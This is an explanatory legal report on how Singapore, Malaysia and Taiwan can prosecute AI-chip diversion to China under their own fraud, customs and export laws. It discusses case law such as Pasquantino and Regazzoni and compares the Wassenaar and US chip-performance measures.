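# Enforcing export controls on AI chips through domestic law without a foreign request

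## AI chip controls and the states the chips pass through

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Many of the chips that still get there travel through a third country, where a trading company buys them, names itself or a local customer as the user, and then sends them on. This is usually called diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared at sale or export. A transit state is a country that the chips pass through or supposedly stay in.

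A transit state has no general duty to enforce American law, but it can prosecute violations of its own laws without a foreign request. In many places it is a crime to lie to a seller, forge a document, misdescribe cargo to customs or export strategic goods without a permit, regardless of US rules. Singapore brought fraud charges of this kind in February 2025, and prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 over servers that allegedly went to China.

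The amount of hardware that moves this way is uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that smuggling would supply about 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and that rented capacity in overseas data centres would supply nearly a third (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Both forecasts were made before the US tightened its rules in November 2026.

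### What the chips are and why the US controls them

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but training and running AI models takes much the same arithmetic. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan.

Buyers seldom receive the chips loose. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro build them into AI servers, the computers that fill data centres, so a criminal case about "Nvidia chips" is usually about servers containing them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that smugglers route these servers through third countries and intermediary companies. Because the servers go as freight, their size does not rule out smuggling, even though one Nvidia system, as the company's co-founder Jensen Huang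 once remarked, weighs nearly two tons and does not fit in a backpack. Much of the possible criminal conduct involves the invoices and customs forms that accompany the shipments.

US rules sort chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each have roughly that TPP, based on the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of these chips.

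The official reason for the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, says in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the chips could serve military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The controls also have a competitive aim, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) as keeping the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's progress. It also reports the objection that controls push China to build its own chips, and the reply that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and that looser rules would fill gaps China cannot yet fill itself.

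The United States adopted its export controls on AI chips unilaterally, without a United Nations or other multilateral decision. This is a large part of why transit states differ over how far to help enforce them.

### What may lawfully go to China

The controls date from October 2022, when BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS extended the controls to those chips and to sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. In 2025, the Trump administration required licences for the H20, another cut-down chip for China, then approved sales in August.

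President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip, to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that go to users in the United States. A US laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the recipient must screen the people who will use them remotely.

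Under the new policy, officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that a congressional committee released and Reuters cites. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing has also been restricting imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Washington never approved sales of Blackwell, the more advanced generation that followed.

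As of early December 2026, a licence for an H200 is possible, shipments from Nvidia have stopped, and anything newer is off limits. None of this helps a smuggler, because the January rule covers only exports from the United States. An application to send an H200 to China from Malaysia, for example, still faces a presumption of denial.

### How US rules follow a chip abroad

Most export controls apply at the border of the state that adopts them. The United States claims a wider reach for its controls through three main mechanisms.

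The simplest control is the re-export licence. Re-export means sending imported goods on to another country. It differs from transshipment, which means moving goods from one carrier to another on the way to their destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security holds, in *Reexports and exports from abroad*, that a US-origin item remains subject to its regulations wherever the item is. A Singaporean company may therefore need a US licence to send a US-origin server to a Malaysian company, even if neither has ever done anything in the United States.

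Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, so US controls reach them through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) sets two conditions, one on the product and one on the destination. A foreign-made chip meets the product condition if it is powerful enough to be on the US list and either is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In the 2024 text, the chip met the destination condition if somebody knew that it was going to a listed country, or to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The destination condition is now worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November 2026 rule kept that scope.

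The controls have a very wide reach in practice because every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary on the 2022 rules. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign-made chip covered by the rule stays covered when it is built into a foreign-made server.

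The Entity List restricts exports by recipient instead of by product. BIS lists foreign companies and people whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled items to them needs a licence, even for a sale within a single foreign country. The list's weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. The Congressional Research Service notes that unlisted Chinese firms have allegedly bought equipment for listed ones.

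Much of this system depends on what the exporter knows. A supplier whom a buyer has convincingly deceived may well escape liability under the American rules, and the buyer is in another country. Until very recently the buyer's account mattered even more, because companies in Singapore and some of its neighbours could buy advanced chips for their own data centres without a US licence, provided they were not headquartered in China. The US ended that exemption only on 19 November 2026, when it began requiring licences for five countries including Singapore and Malaysia. Selling a server to a Singaporean company in 2024 was therefore generally lawful under US law if the declared user was the real one.

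### From order to diversion

A single server might go from an American supplier to a buyer in Singapore, then to Malaysia and perhaps another country, a route like the one Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, described in March 2025.

Before accepting an order, the supplier asks the buyer for an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares in writing who will use the goods and where, and that they will not pass to anyone else. If the buyer is a distributor, a company that resells goods, it makes the declaration on behalf of a customer the supplier may never meet. In the Singapore case, for example, Reuters reported in 2026 that prosecutors allege three people misled Dell into thinking that a company called Aperia International would be the end user.

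The supplier then checks the buyer. BIS's 2025 guidance recommends that suppliers vet customers, obtain end-use certificates and ask whether the buyer has a data centre able to run the machines. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* lists warning signs including a residential address and a sudden jump in orders. Company staff must inspect a client's premises when it buys more than eight high-end servers, according to a document from Taiwanese prosecutors described in AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). A determined buyer can defeat such checks with a sham website or help from someone inside the supplier.

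Once the server moves, the exporter files a customs declaration where it leaves, and the importer or its freight agent files another where it arrives. If the server then leaves the transit state, someone files a third. The server may go to a different country from the invoice, often for legitimate reasons, so a mismatch between the billing and delivery addresses is weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in one recent financial year, but its government said that only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came there for use in its data centres.

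| Point in the chain | Possible false statement | Who relies on it | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Buyer names a false end user and promises not to pass the server on | Supplier or distributor | Transit state, where the buyer signs; often the United States, where the supplier decides |
| Vetting | Sham website or premises; an employee's false report of a visit | Supplier's compliance staff | Transit state, or wherever the employee works |
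| Dispatch | Export declaration gives the transit state as the final destination | Customs at the place of departure | Country of assembly, such as Taiwan or the United States |
| Arrival | Import or transshipment papers misstate the user or the goods | Customs of the transit state | Transit state |
| Onward shipment | Export declaration gives a further false destination | Customs of the transit state, then of the next country | Transit state, then perhaps a second one |
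| Delivery | Possibly none | Nobody | China |

Most of the rows concern steps outside the United States. The last, delivery to the final user, matters as evidence. Everyone still involved by then may know where the server is going, so there may be no lie left to prosecute, but the delivery is the best proof that the earlier statements were false. Those statements and the proof tend to be in different countries. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs records this difficulty in its *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025). The minister knew that the servers had gone to Malaysia, but he could not see past Singapore's borders and did not know for certain whether they had gone further.

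Location checks could narrow the gap. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in, but its use is optional for customers, and the company has opposed a bill in Congress that would make location checks compulsory. For now, investigators depend mostly on paper records.

### What a transit state can do

A government that learns of a diverted server may conclude that nobody has broken its own law and do nothing. If it wants to act, it has three options.

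A transit state could apply the US regulations directly, treating a breach as an offence that its own courts can punish. This is the least promising option because, under the foreign public law rule, courts do not enforce another state's penal, tax or similar public laws, and a prosecutor in Kuala Lumpur cannot simply charge someone under a US Commerce Department regulation.

A state that the chips pass through could help the United States, on request, with an American case. Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence, such as bank records or witness statements, for another's criminal case. If the United States also wants the suspect, it requests extradition, which normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both states (dual criminality). The trial still takes place in the United States, for an offence under American law.

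A state could instead open a case under its own law without a foreign request. This report is about these own-initiative cases. The prosecutor must show that someone broke a domestic law, but doesn't need to show that anyone broke a US rule. If the case is brought under an export law, it depends on whether the chips are on the state's control list (its list of goods that need an export licence) or fall under a catch-all control, which requires notice or a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited use. The case may also be brought for an ordinary offence such as fraud, forgery or a false customs declaration. Any of these export or ordinary offences can also serve as the predicate offence, the crime that produced the proceeds, in a money laundering case.

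The Singapore charges are the clearest example so far. The minister said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any government, and that the United States had made no request. He also said the case was unrelated to the circumvention of US export controls, though at the same press conference he said that Singapore expects companies there to take other countries' unilateral controls into account. Although Singapore began the investigation on its own, it asked the United States and Malaysia for information, and told the United States it would support any US investigation if the servers turned out to contain controlled items.

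## Why applying one's own law differs from enforcing another state's controls

Singapore and Malaysia both say they do not enforce American export controls, yet both are investigating companies suspected of diverting American chips. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters on 24 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around those controls, and that his government was working on a mechanism that would let the United States enforce them itself. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries".

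Whether such independence is real in practice, given the pressure from Washington and Beijing, is partly a political question. The legal distinction behind it is old and fairly well settled, and it determines what a prosecutor must prove.

### Unilateral controls and United Nations obligations

A transit state may decline to enforce the US chip controls because it never agreed to them. But under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, so Singapore and Malaysia must enforce its binding sanctions resolutions. Resolution 2397 of 2017, for example, bars all member states from supplying North Korea with industrial machinery in tariff categories that include computers. If a server in Singapore were on its way to Pyongyang, Singapore would have an international duty to stop it, regardless of US licensing policy at the time. No comparable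 UN embargo covers China, which could veto one as a permanent member of the Council.

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, is closer to ordinary trade control. It requires every state to have and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Those laws must include controls on exports, transit, transshipment, re-exports and end users, which is one reason many transit states have export control laws. But the resolution concerns goods related to those weapons and their means of delivery, and it includes no list of AI chips. A government may add powerful chips to its control list, but the resolution does not require it to copy the American list or to treat every commercial data centre in China as a weapons programme.

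Even UN sanctions generally reach a trader through domestic legislation, so a prosecutor still charges a domestic offence. What changes is whether the state was free not to create that offence. (Taiwan, which is not a UN member, adopts such measures by its own choice.)

### What territory allows a transit state to do

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to make law from jurisdiction to enforce it. A state exercises the first when it passes a rule about conduct, and the second when its officers search, seize, arrest, try or punish. States sometimes make rules for conduct abroad, but they may not send officers there to enforce them without the other state's consent.

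Under its re-export rules, the United States can require a Malaysian company to obtain a licence, but American agents cannot search the company's warehouse in Johor unless Malaysia agrees. They can arrest its director if he later lands in California, and BIS can put the company on the Entity List. Both measures rely on US power over its own territory and exporters.

A transit state has both powers inside its borders. If somebody in Singapore lies about a server, the Singapore police can investigate, even if the person is Chinese, the supplier American and the server made in Taiwan. The same principle applies to other crimes, so a country can prosecute the theft of a tourist's camera regardless of where the tourist or the camera came from. Shanmugam relied on this principle in the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. He said that false representations made in Singapore about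 the servers' final destination would be an offence there, and that the other countries in the chain would have to enforce their own laws.

Exports work in much the same way, because customs officers have authority over goods that cross their border. CNA reports that the servers in Singapore's current investigation went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Singapore law still applies to the declarations the companies made in Singapore.

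Two states can sometimes claim jurisdiction over the same fraud. A buyer in Singapore might email a false end-user statement to a sales office in Texas, where an employee reads it and approves the order for a server. The fraud has a real connection with both places, but whether Singapore can charge it depends on the wording of the offence, particularly which parts of the conduct must happen in Singapore. A territorial connection gives a legislature the authority to create an offence, but a prosecutor can charge only conduct that an existing offence covers. If the only lie came from a person in Malaysia and deceived another person in Malaysia, Singapore would ordinarily have nothing to charge, even if the server had passed through its port.

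### The foreign public law rule

A government usually cannot enforce its public law abroad by suing in a foreign court. Lord Lloyd-Jones (2023) sets out the current English version of this foreign public law rule in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others*. The rule bars both direct and indirect enforcement. Enforcement is direct when the foreign state relies on its own public law to obtain money, property or some other remedy. It is indirect when the claim takes another form but would in substance give that law effect abroad.

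The Privy Council's *Huntington v Attrill*, reported in 1893, is a leading authority on what counts as a penal law. Huntington had won a judgment in New York against Attrill, whom a state statute made liable for a company's debts because of false representations. When Huntington sued on that judgment in Ontario, Attrill argued that the statute was penal and that the judgment therefore could not be enforced there. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Canada, held that Huntington could sue because he was a private person protecting his own rights. It also held that the Ontario court had to decide for itself whether the statute was penal, whatever New York's courts called it.

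Lord Watson's definition of a penal law in *Huntington v Attrill* covered all breaches of public law that a government, or someone representing the public, could punish with a fine or otherwise. A penalty for breaking US export rules falls well within that definition.

Tax is the other classic example. *Government of India, Ministry of Finance (Revenue Division) v Taylor and another* (1955), a House of Lords case, concerned an English company that had run electricity and tram services in Delhi. In 1947 the company sold the business to the Indian government for about 8.2 million rupees and moved the money to England. A few weeks after the sale, India extended its income tax to capital gains, backdated to the end of the previous month, and it later demanded about 1.65 million rupees. The company's liquidator refused to pay. Nobody seriously doubted that the company owed some tax under Indian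 law, but the House of Lords held that India could not collect it through an English court.

Lord Keith gave two possible reasons in *Taylor* for not enforcing foreign tax claims. A state that collects tax abroad extends its sovereign power into another state's territory, and a court that rules on foreign taxes may embarrass its own government. Lloyd-Jones prefers the sovereignty explanation, partly because English judges now criticise foreign governments quite often in asylum and extradition cases. On that explanation, the United States could not sue in an English court to collect an export control fine, and a Singapore court following the same principle would also refuse the claim.

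In the 2023 case, Denmark's tax authority alleged that fraudsters had tricked it into refunding about £1.44 billion in tax they had never paid. The Supreme Court held that the rule did not bar the claim because Denmark was trying to recover stolen money, and its tax system was only the setting for the alleged theft. Malaysia's Court of Appeal had reached the same conclusion in 2021 in a parallel Danish claim. Lloyd-Jones accepts, however, that the rule would still bar a claim to recover fraudulently evaded tax.

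All of these were civil claims. A criminal charge under the US export regulations would fail at an earlier stage, because a criminal court can only try offences under its own country's law. This is also true in Taiwan, where English precedents have no authority.

### Refusing to help break a foreign export ban

Courts can take account of a foreign law without enforcing it. The best-known example, *Regazzoni v KC Sethia* (1958), concerned an export ban and a plan to hide the goods' destination by shipping them through a third country.

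In the 1950s India prohibited direct and indirect exports to South Africa in protest at the treatment of Indians there. Sethia, an English company, agreed to sell Indian jute to Regazzoni, a buyer living in Switzerland, for delivery to Genoa. Both sides knew the jute was meant to go on to South Africa. Sethia backed out, and Regazzoni sued and lost.

In *Regazzoni v. K. C. Sethia (1944) Ltd* (1956), the Court of Appeal refused to help either party carry out a jute deal that would have broken an Indian ban. It treated this refusal as recognition of the ban, not as enforcement of a foreign penal, revenue or political law. India received no fine or confiscated jute, and the court ordered nobody to obey Indian law. The House of Lords agreed the following year. Lord Reid explained that the question was one of English public policy, which had to be considered against the background of relations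 between states.

Suppose two Singapore companies secretly agree to send American servers to China through Malaysia, and one then fails to pay the other. A Singapore court might well refuse to enforce their contract. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered the doctrine behind such refusals in 1980, in a case about operations in Singapore to deceive Indonesian customs over the value of imports, according to *The Enforcement of Contracts Involving Corruption or Illegality in Other Countries* (1997), a lecture given at the Singapore Academy of Law.

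The lecture also describes the doctrine as uncertain. It probably doesn't apply if one party knew nothing of the plan, and it is unclear how close the connection with the foreign country must be. An Ontario court once upheld the lease of a warehouse on the Canadian side of the Detroit River, where liquor was stored until American boats collected it during Prohibition. Courts have usually not enforced embargoes that the United States has tried to impose outside its territory.

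India's ban applied to goods leaving India, so it is comparable to a US control on a server leaving California. A US control on a server already in Malaysia is a much broader assertion of authority, and *Regazzoni* gives it weaker support. *Regazzoni* also does not create a crime, so a smuggler might be unable to recover his money in court but would not face prison under that decision.

### Punishing a fraud aimed at a foreign law

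In *Pasquantino v United States* (2005), the United States went further and used its own criminal law to punish a scheme to evade Canadian taxes. Between 1996 and 2000, David and Carl Pasquantino telephoned from New York to order liquor from discount shops in Maryland. Arthur Hilts and other drivers hid it in their vehicles and took it into Canada without declaring it. Canadian tax was about twice the purchase price. American prosecutors charged the three men with wire fraud, which here meant using interstate telephone calls in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions five to four (judgment available on FindLaw).

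Justice Thomas, for the majority, first had to identify property that the men had tried to take. He held that Canada's right to the unpaid tax was property because a right to be paid money has economic value. He distinguished *Cleveland*, an earlier case in which a man had lied to get a video poker licence from Louisiana. The man had not taken property from the state, because its interest in choosing who held its licences was "purely regulatory".

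The defendants also relied on the rule against enforcing foreign tax laws. Thomas replied that, at its core, the rule bars collecting foreign taxes, whereas the United States was punishing domestic crime under its own statute. He conceded that the prosecution "enforces" Canadian tax law in an attenuated sense, but he knew of no decision before 1952, when Congress passed the wire fraud statute, that clearly barred such a case. He saw little danger of diplomatic friction because the executive branch, which conducts foreign relations, had chosen to prosecute. He added that the offence was complete once the men carried out their scheme inside the United States, whether or not it succeeded.

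Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the American court was enforcing Canada's tax law for it without clear authority from Congress, and her argument is hard to dismiss. The prosecutors could not have won without proving that the men meant to break Canadian tax law. Canadian law also determined much of the punishment, because the trial court set the sentences partly by the duty evaded, which it put at over $2.5 million for the Pasquantinos and over $1.1 million for Hilts. Congress had already passed a law against smuggling into other countries, but had limited it to countries that punish smuggling into the United States, and Canada was not one of them. Canada had itself indicted the three men but had not asked for their extradition.

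*Pasquantino* interprets an American statute and does not bind courts in Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan, but its reasoning about who brings the case, and why, applies fairly easily there. A Singapore prosecutor who charges someone for a lie told in Singapore is enforcing Singapore's criminal law, even if the United States welcomes the result.

The reasoning about property in Pasquantino v. United States transfers badly to chip exports. Canada had lost tax revenue in that case, whereas the US government's interest in where chips end up is much more like Louisiana's interest in its poker licences, which the Supreme Court held in Cleveland v. United States were not property in the state's hands. The US government would therefore be a weak choice of victim under a fraud offence that requires a loss of property. The prosecutor needs a different victim, such as the supplier who handed over the servers,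 or an offence that does not require a loss of property, such as a false customs declaration.

A chip case in which the supplier is the victim may be even easier to defend than *Pasquantino*. Ginsburg wrote in a footnote that fraud on a foreign company is "of a different order" because it does not necessarily depend on foreign law. The majority disagreed, reasoning that foreign law may be needed to show what the company owned. In most server cases, the company's ownership is unlikely to be in dispute.

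### Four questions for a chip case

These decisions suggest a working test for whether a state is applying its own law, based on whose rule the defendant broke, what the prosecutor must prove, who the victim is, and whether the case could proceed without the foreign control. No court has adopted the test in this form. The table applies it to three situations.

| | False end-user statement | Export without a local permit | Sale that breaks only US rules |
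|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rule? | The transit state's fraud law | The transit state's export law | The United States' |
| What must the prosecutor prove? | A knowingly false statement, plus whatever intent or effect the offence requires | Controlled goods left, or were about to leave, without a permit | A US licence requirement and its breach |
| Who is the victim? | Usually the supplier | No individual; the offence protects the state's own control system | No one in the transit state |
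| Does it survive repeal of the US control? | Usually, if repeal comes after the lie | Yes, if the local rule stands on its own | No |

The answer on repeal is least clear for the false end-user statement. If the US repealed its chip controls tomorrow, a lie told in 2024 would still have been a lie, and the supplier would still have acted on it. But Ginsburg's objection concerned what would have happened if the foreign law had never existed. Without US controls, a supplier might not have asked who the end user was, or might not have cared about the answer. It could have had other reasons to ask, such as a warranty or a sales territory, but in most chip cases the US rules are probably the main reason. So the offence is domestic, but US law partly created the situation that led to the lie.

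An export rule's independence from foreign controls depends largely on how it defines the goods. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export, re-export, transship or transit what its trade ministry calls "high-performance US AI chips", CNA reports. A prosecutor under such a rule must show that the goods fit the description and that the exporter had no permit. If a state instead defined its controlled goods as whatever US regulations restrict, a US repeal could leave the local offence with no goods to cover. The state would still be enforcing its own statute, but a foreign government would decide which goods it covered.

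A sale in Malaysia can break US rules without breaking Malaysian law. Suppose a Malaysian company buys servers for its own data centre and imports them, for which Malaysia requires no permit. It later changes its plans and sells them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company, which runs them in Johor. Nobody has made a false statement, and nothing has left Malaysia. The sale may well need a US licence because the buyer's parent is Chinese, but a Malaysian prosecutor has nothing to charge unless someone has also broken Malaysian law. Malaysia could share what it knows with the US government, or its parliament could change the law for future sales.

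### The foreign control as a fact in the trial

US controls may come up repeatedly in a domestic fraud trial. To show that a false end-user statement mattered, the prosecutor will probably call an employee of the supplier. The employee can explain that the company asked about the end user because of US controls and would have refused the order if it had known the servers were going to China. The court then has to accept that the controls existed and that the supplier acted on them, but it does not have to find that the defendant broke them. Even a supplier that had misread the US rules and was more cautious than necessary could truthfully say that the lie had deceived it.

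The lecture *The Enforcement of Contracts Involving Corruption or Illegality in Other Countries* describes foreign law used in this way as a mere "datum" for the local court's own policy. A datum still needs proof, and *Pasquantino* shows how casually a court may treat it. The evidence for the Canadian tax rate was a customs officer's estimate of roughly $100 on a $56 case of liquor, and Ginsburg complained that nobody had checked it against Canadian law. A chip prosecutor can avoid most of that trouble by building the case on the identity of the user and not on the details of the US regulations. (Extradition judges meet a related problem under dual criminality, as in Canada's proceedings against the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou.)

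The distinction could weaken at sentencing. A Singapore judge can measure the seriousness of a fraud by the value of the servers, the number of false documents, or the damage to Singapore's reputation as a place to do business, which the home affairs minister gave as a reason for acting. But if the judge added years because the chips had helped Chinese AI companies, the defendant could fairly complain of being punished for defying American policy, an objection similar to the one the dissenters raised in *Pasquantino*.

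Defendants can also use the foreign control in their defence. A defendant who named the wrong user before the US licence exemption ended in November 2026 might argue that the real user was an eligible company elsewhere in the region, and that the supplier would have sold the servers anyway. That argument is much weaker if the real user was in China, so investigators have good reason to trace the servers to their final destination even when the only charge is lying about the user.

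## Export offences under a state's own control list

A state that puts advanced chips on its own control list can prosecute the export itself. The offence is sending listed goods abroad without a permit, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that a supplier was deceived or that a US rule was broken. This is the most direct domestic route, but Singapore and Taiwan have both had to bring their chip cases under other laws. Neither had made it a crime to export AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Taiwan is now trying to criminalise these exports. Its control list has no entry for AI chips, and its law treats China as an ordinary destination for nearly everything on the list.

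### What the prosecutor has to prove

To convict a trader in Taipei of an export offence for shipping a server to Shenzhen, a prosecutor generally has to show that the server matches an entry on the control list, that exporting it to China requires a licence, that the trader had none, and that he acted with the knowledge or intent the offence requires.

Control list entries describe goods by what they can do, not by brand, so the evidence that the server matches an entry is usually a manufacturer's data sheet or an engineer's testimony. If the server is already in China, nobody can examine it, and the prosecutor has to establish the model from invoices, serial numbers and packing lists.

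Prosecutors can more easily prove that an exporter had no licence, because the licensing authority can search its own records. A licence to export goods to Malaysia does not cover an exporter who knowingly sends them to China.

A flow chart from Taiwan's trade administration (貿易署), *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), allows three working days for an ordinary export permit application. Applications involving doubtful buyers take longer. The agency responsible for the type of goods has ten working days to say whether the declared use fits the product, and overseas offices or other agencies have fifteen to check the buyer. The trade administration then collects their opinions, along with those of US officials who help with the checks. US officials therefore already advise on some Taiwanese licensing decisions, although Taiwan makes the final decision.

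Reviewers look for a risk of weapons proliferation. A server for an ordinary commercial data centre in Shenzhen might well pass that test, so a government that wants to stop such exports has to change the grounds for refusal as well as the control list.

Knowledge is probably the hardest element to prove in a diversion case. Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes negligence only where a statute expressly says so, and the export offence in its Foreign Trade Act has no such provision. The prosecutor therefore has to prove intent, which includes foreseeing that the goods would reach a restricted area and accepting that outcome. A freight agent who believed a false invoice would have a defence that the trader who wrote it would lack.

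Taiwanese prosecutors bring cases under this Act. In January 2025 the Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院) dismissed appeals by both the prosecutors and GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte. The case concerned a sales manager who could approve and ship orders of up to 100 units on her own. The court found that the company had a duty to train its staff in the export rules and check that they followed them.

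### Why many control lists miss AI chips

Most governments base their control lists on those of a few international groups. For computers and chips, the relevant group is the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 member states agree on a common list of arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each state then writes the list into its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) groups the dual-use goods into numbered categories, and the third is electronics.

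Wassenaar members change the list by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block a new entry. National adoption takes further time. BIS adopted some of the changes agreed in December 2021 only in August 2022, and the rest in a later rule.

In October 2022 the United States, without waiting for consensus, created its own control list entries for advanced computing chips (3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as an expansion of the controls on both. Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones. The Wassenaar list does not include 3A090, so a state that copies that list does not get the entry.

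Taiwan is not a member of Wassenaar but bases its control list on those of Wassenaar and similar groups. In March 2025 the Control Yuan (監察院), the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials, criticised this dependence in its *調查報告* (investigation report). News that four Taiwanese companies had allegedly helped build chip plants linked to Huawei prompted the report. The Control Yuan found that the international regimes were decades old, hard to amend and too slow to keep up with the technology. It recommended that Taiwan follow Japan and the Netherlands, which had tightened their controls through domestic legislation.

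More than a year and a half later, on 2 November 2026, Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, told a legislative hearing that Taiwan's list still had no counterpart to 3A090, 呂 reported in *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*.

### Two servers under two measures

The Wassenaar list covers powerful computers, but an AI server may not qualify as one because the list rates computers by adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long. These suit weather models and nuclear simulations, in which small rounding errors can build up. AI models can work with much less precise numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and Nvidia has designed its newest AI chips mainly for those.

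The calculation is short. For each processor, take the peak number of 64-bit additions and multiplications per second, in trillions, and multiply it by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, a design known from older supercomputers, and 0.3 for anything else. Then add up the results:

APP = (weight × 64-bit rate) for processor 1 + the same for processor 2, and so on.

The Wassenaar limit for computers is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). It was 29 WT for several years, and the members later raised it to 70 WT.

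Nvidia rates an H100 at 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second. With the ordinary weight of 0.3, a server with eight of them has an APP of 8 × 34 × 0.3, or about 82 WT. The APP is about 161 WT at the higher rate of 67 trillion, which the H100 reaches on its tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. The server exceeds both limits at either rate.

The B300, the chip in the Taiwanese case of 2026, belongs to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. A server with eight of them performs only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so its APP is 10 × 0.3, or 3 WT. With the vector weight, it would still be just 9 WT.

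TPP, the newer American measure, gives the opposite ranking. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. A B300 performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. The B300's TPP is higher on 4-bit arithmetic, at about 54,000, and the US rule uses the highest figure.

| | Eight-GPU H100 server | Eight-GPU B300 server |
|---|---|---|
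| 64-bit operations per second, whole server | 272 trillion | 10 trillion |
| APP, whole server | 82 WT | 3 WT |
| Above the Wassenaar limit of 29 WT? | Yes | No |
| Above the later limit of 70 WT? | Yes | No |
| TPP of each chip, on 8-bit arithmetic | 15,800 | 36,000 |
| Above the US limit of 4,800 per chip? | Yes | Yes |

The older measure, APP, misses the newer server. A B300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, but the B300 server has less than 4% of the H100 server's APP.

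Lowering the APP limit enough to cover a B300 server, with its eight GPUs, would also cover a great deal of ordinary office and data-centre equipment. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2023), US officials raised a related limit, for computer software and technology, from 15 to 24 WT because ordinary processors were getting faster. They expected a single processor to reach as much as 2.5 WT by about 2025. Two such processors would have a higher APP than the B300 server. A state that wants to control AI servers needs a measure that counts low-precision arithmetic, as TPP does, or a list of named products.

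The entry for powerful computers on a Wassenaar-based list does not cover a B300 server, though another entry, such as one for encryption, might.

### Taiwan's two penalties

Article 13 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) forbids exporting "strategic high-tech goods" to any destination without authorisation and requires exporters to declare the use and end user truthfully. The ministry decides which goods are listed and which destinations are restricted areas, and publishes both in a notice.

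Whether an unauthorised export is a crime depends on its destination. Under Article 27, sending listed goods to a restricted area without a permit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about $92,500), or both. Under Article 27-2, sending them anywhere else without a permit brings only an administrative penalty. The trade administration can fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, suspend its trading for up to a year, or cancel its registration as an exporter.

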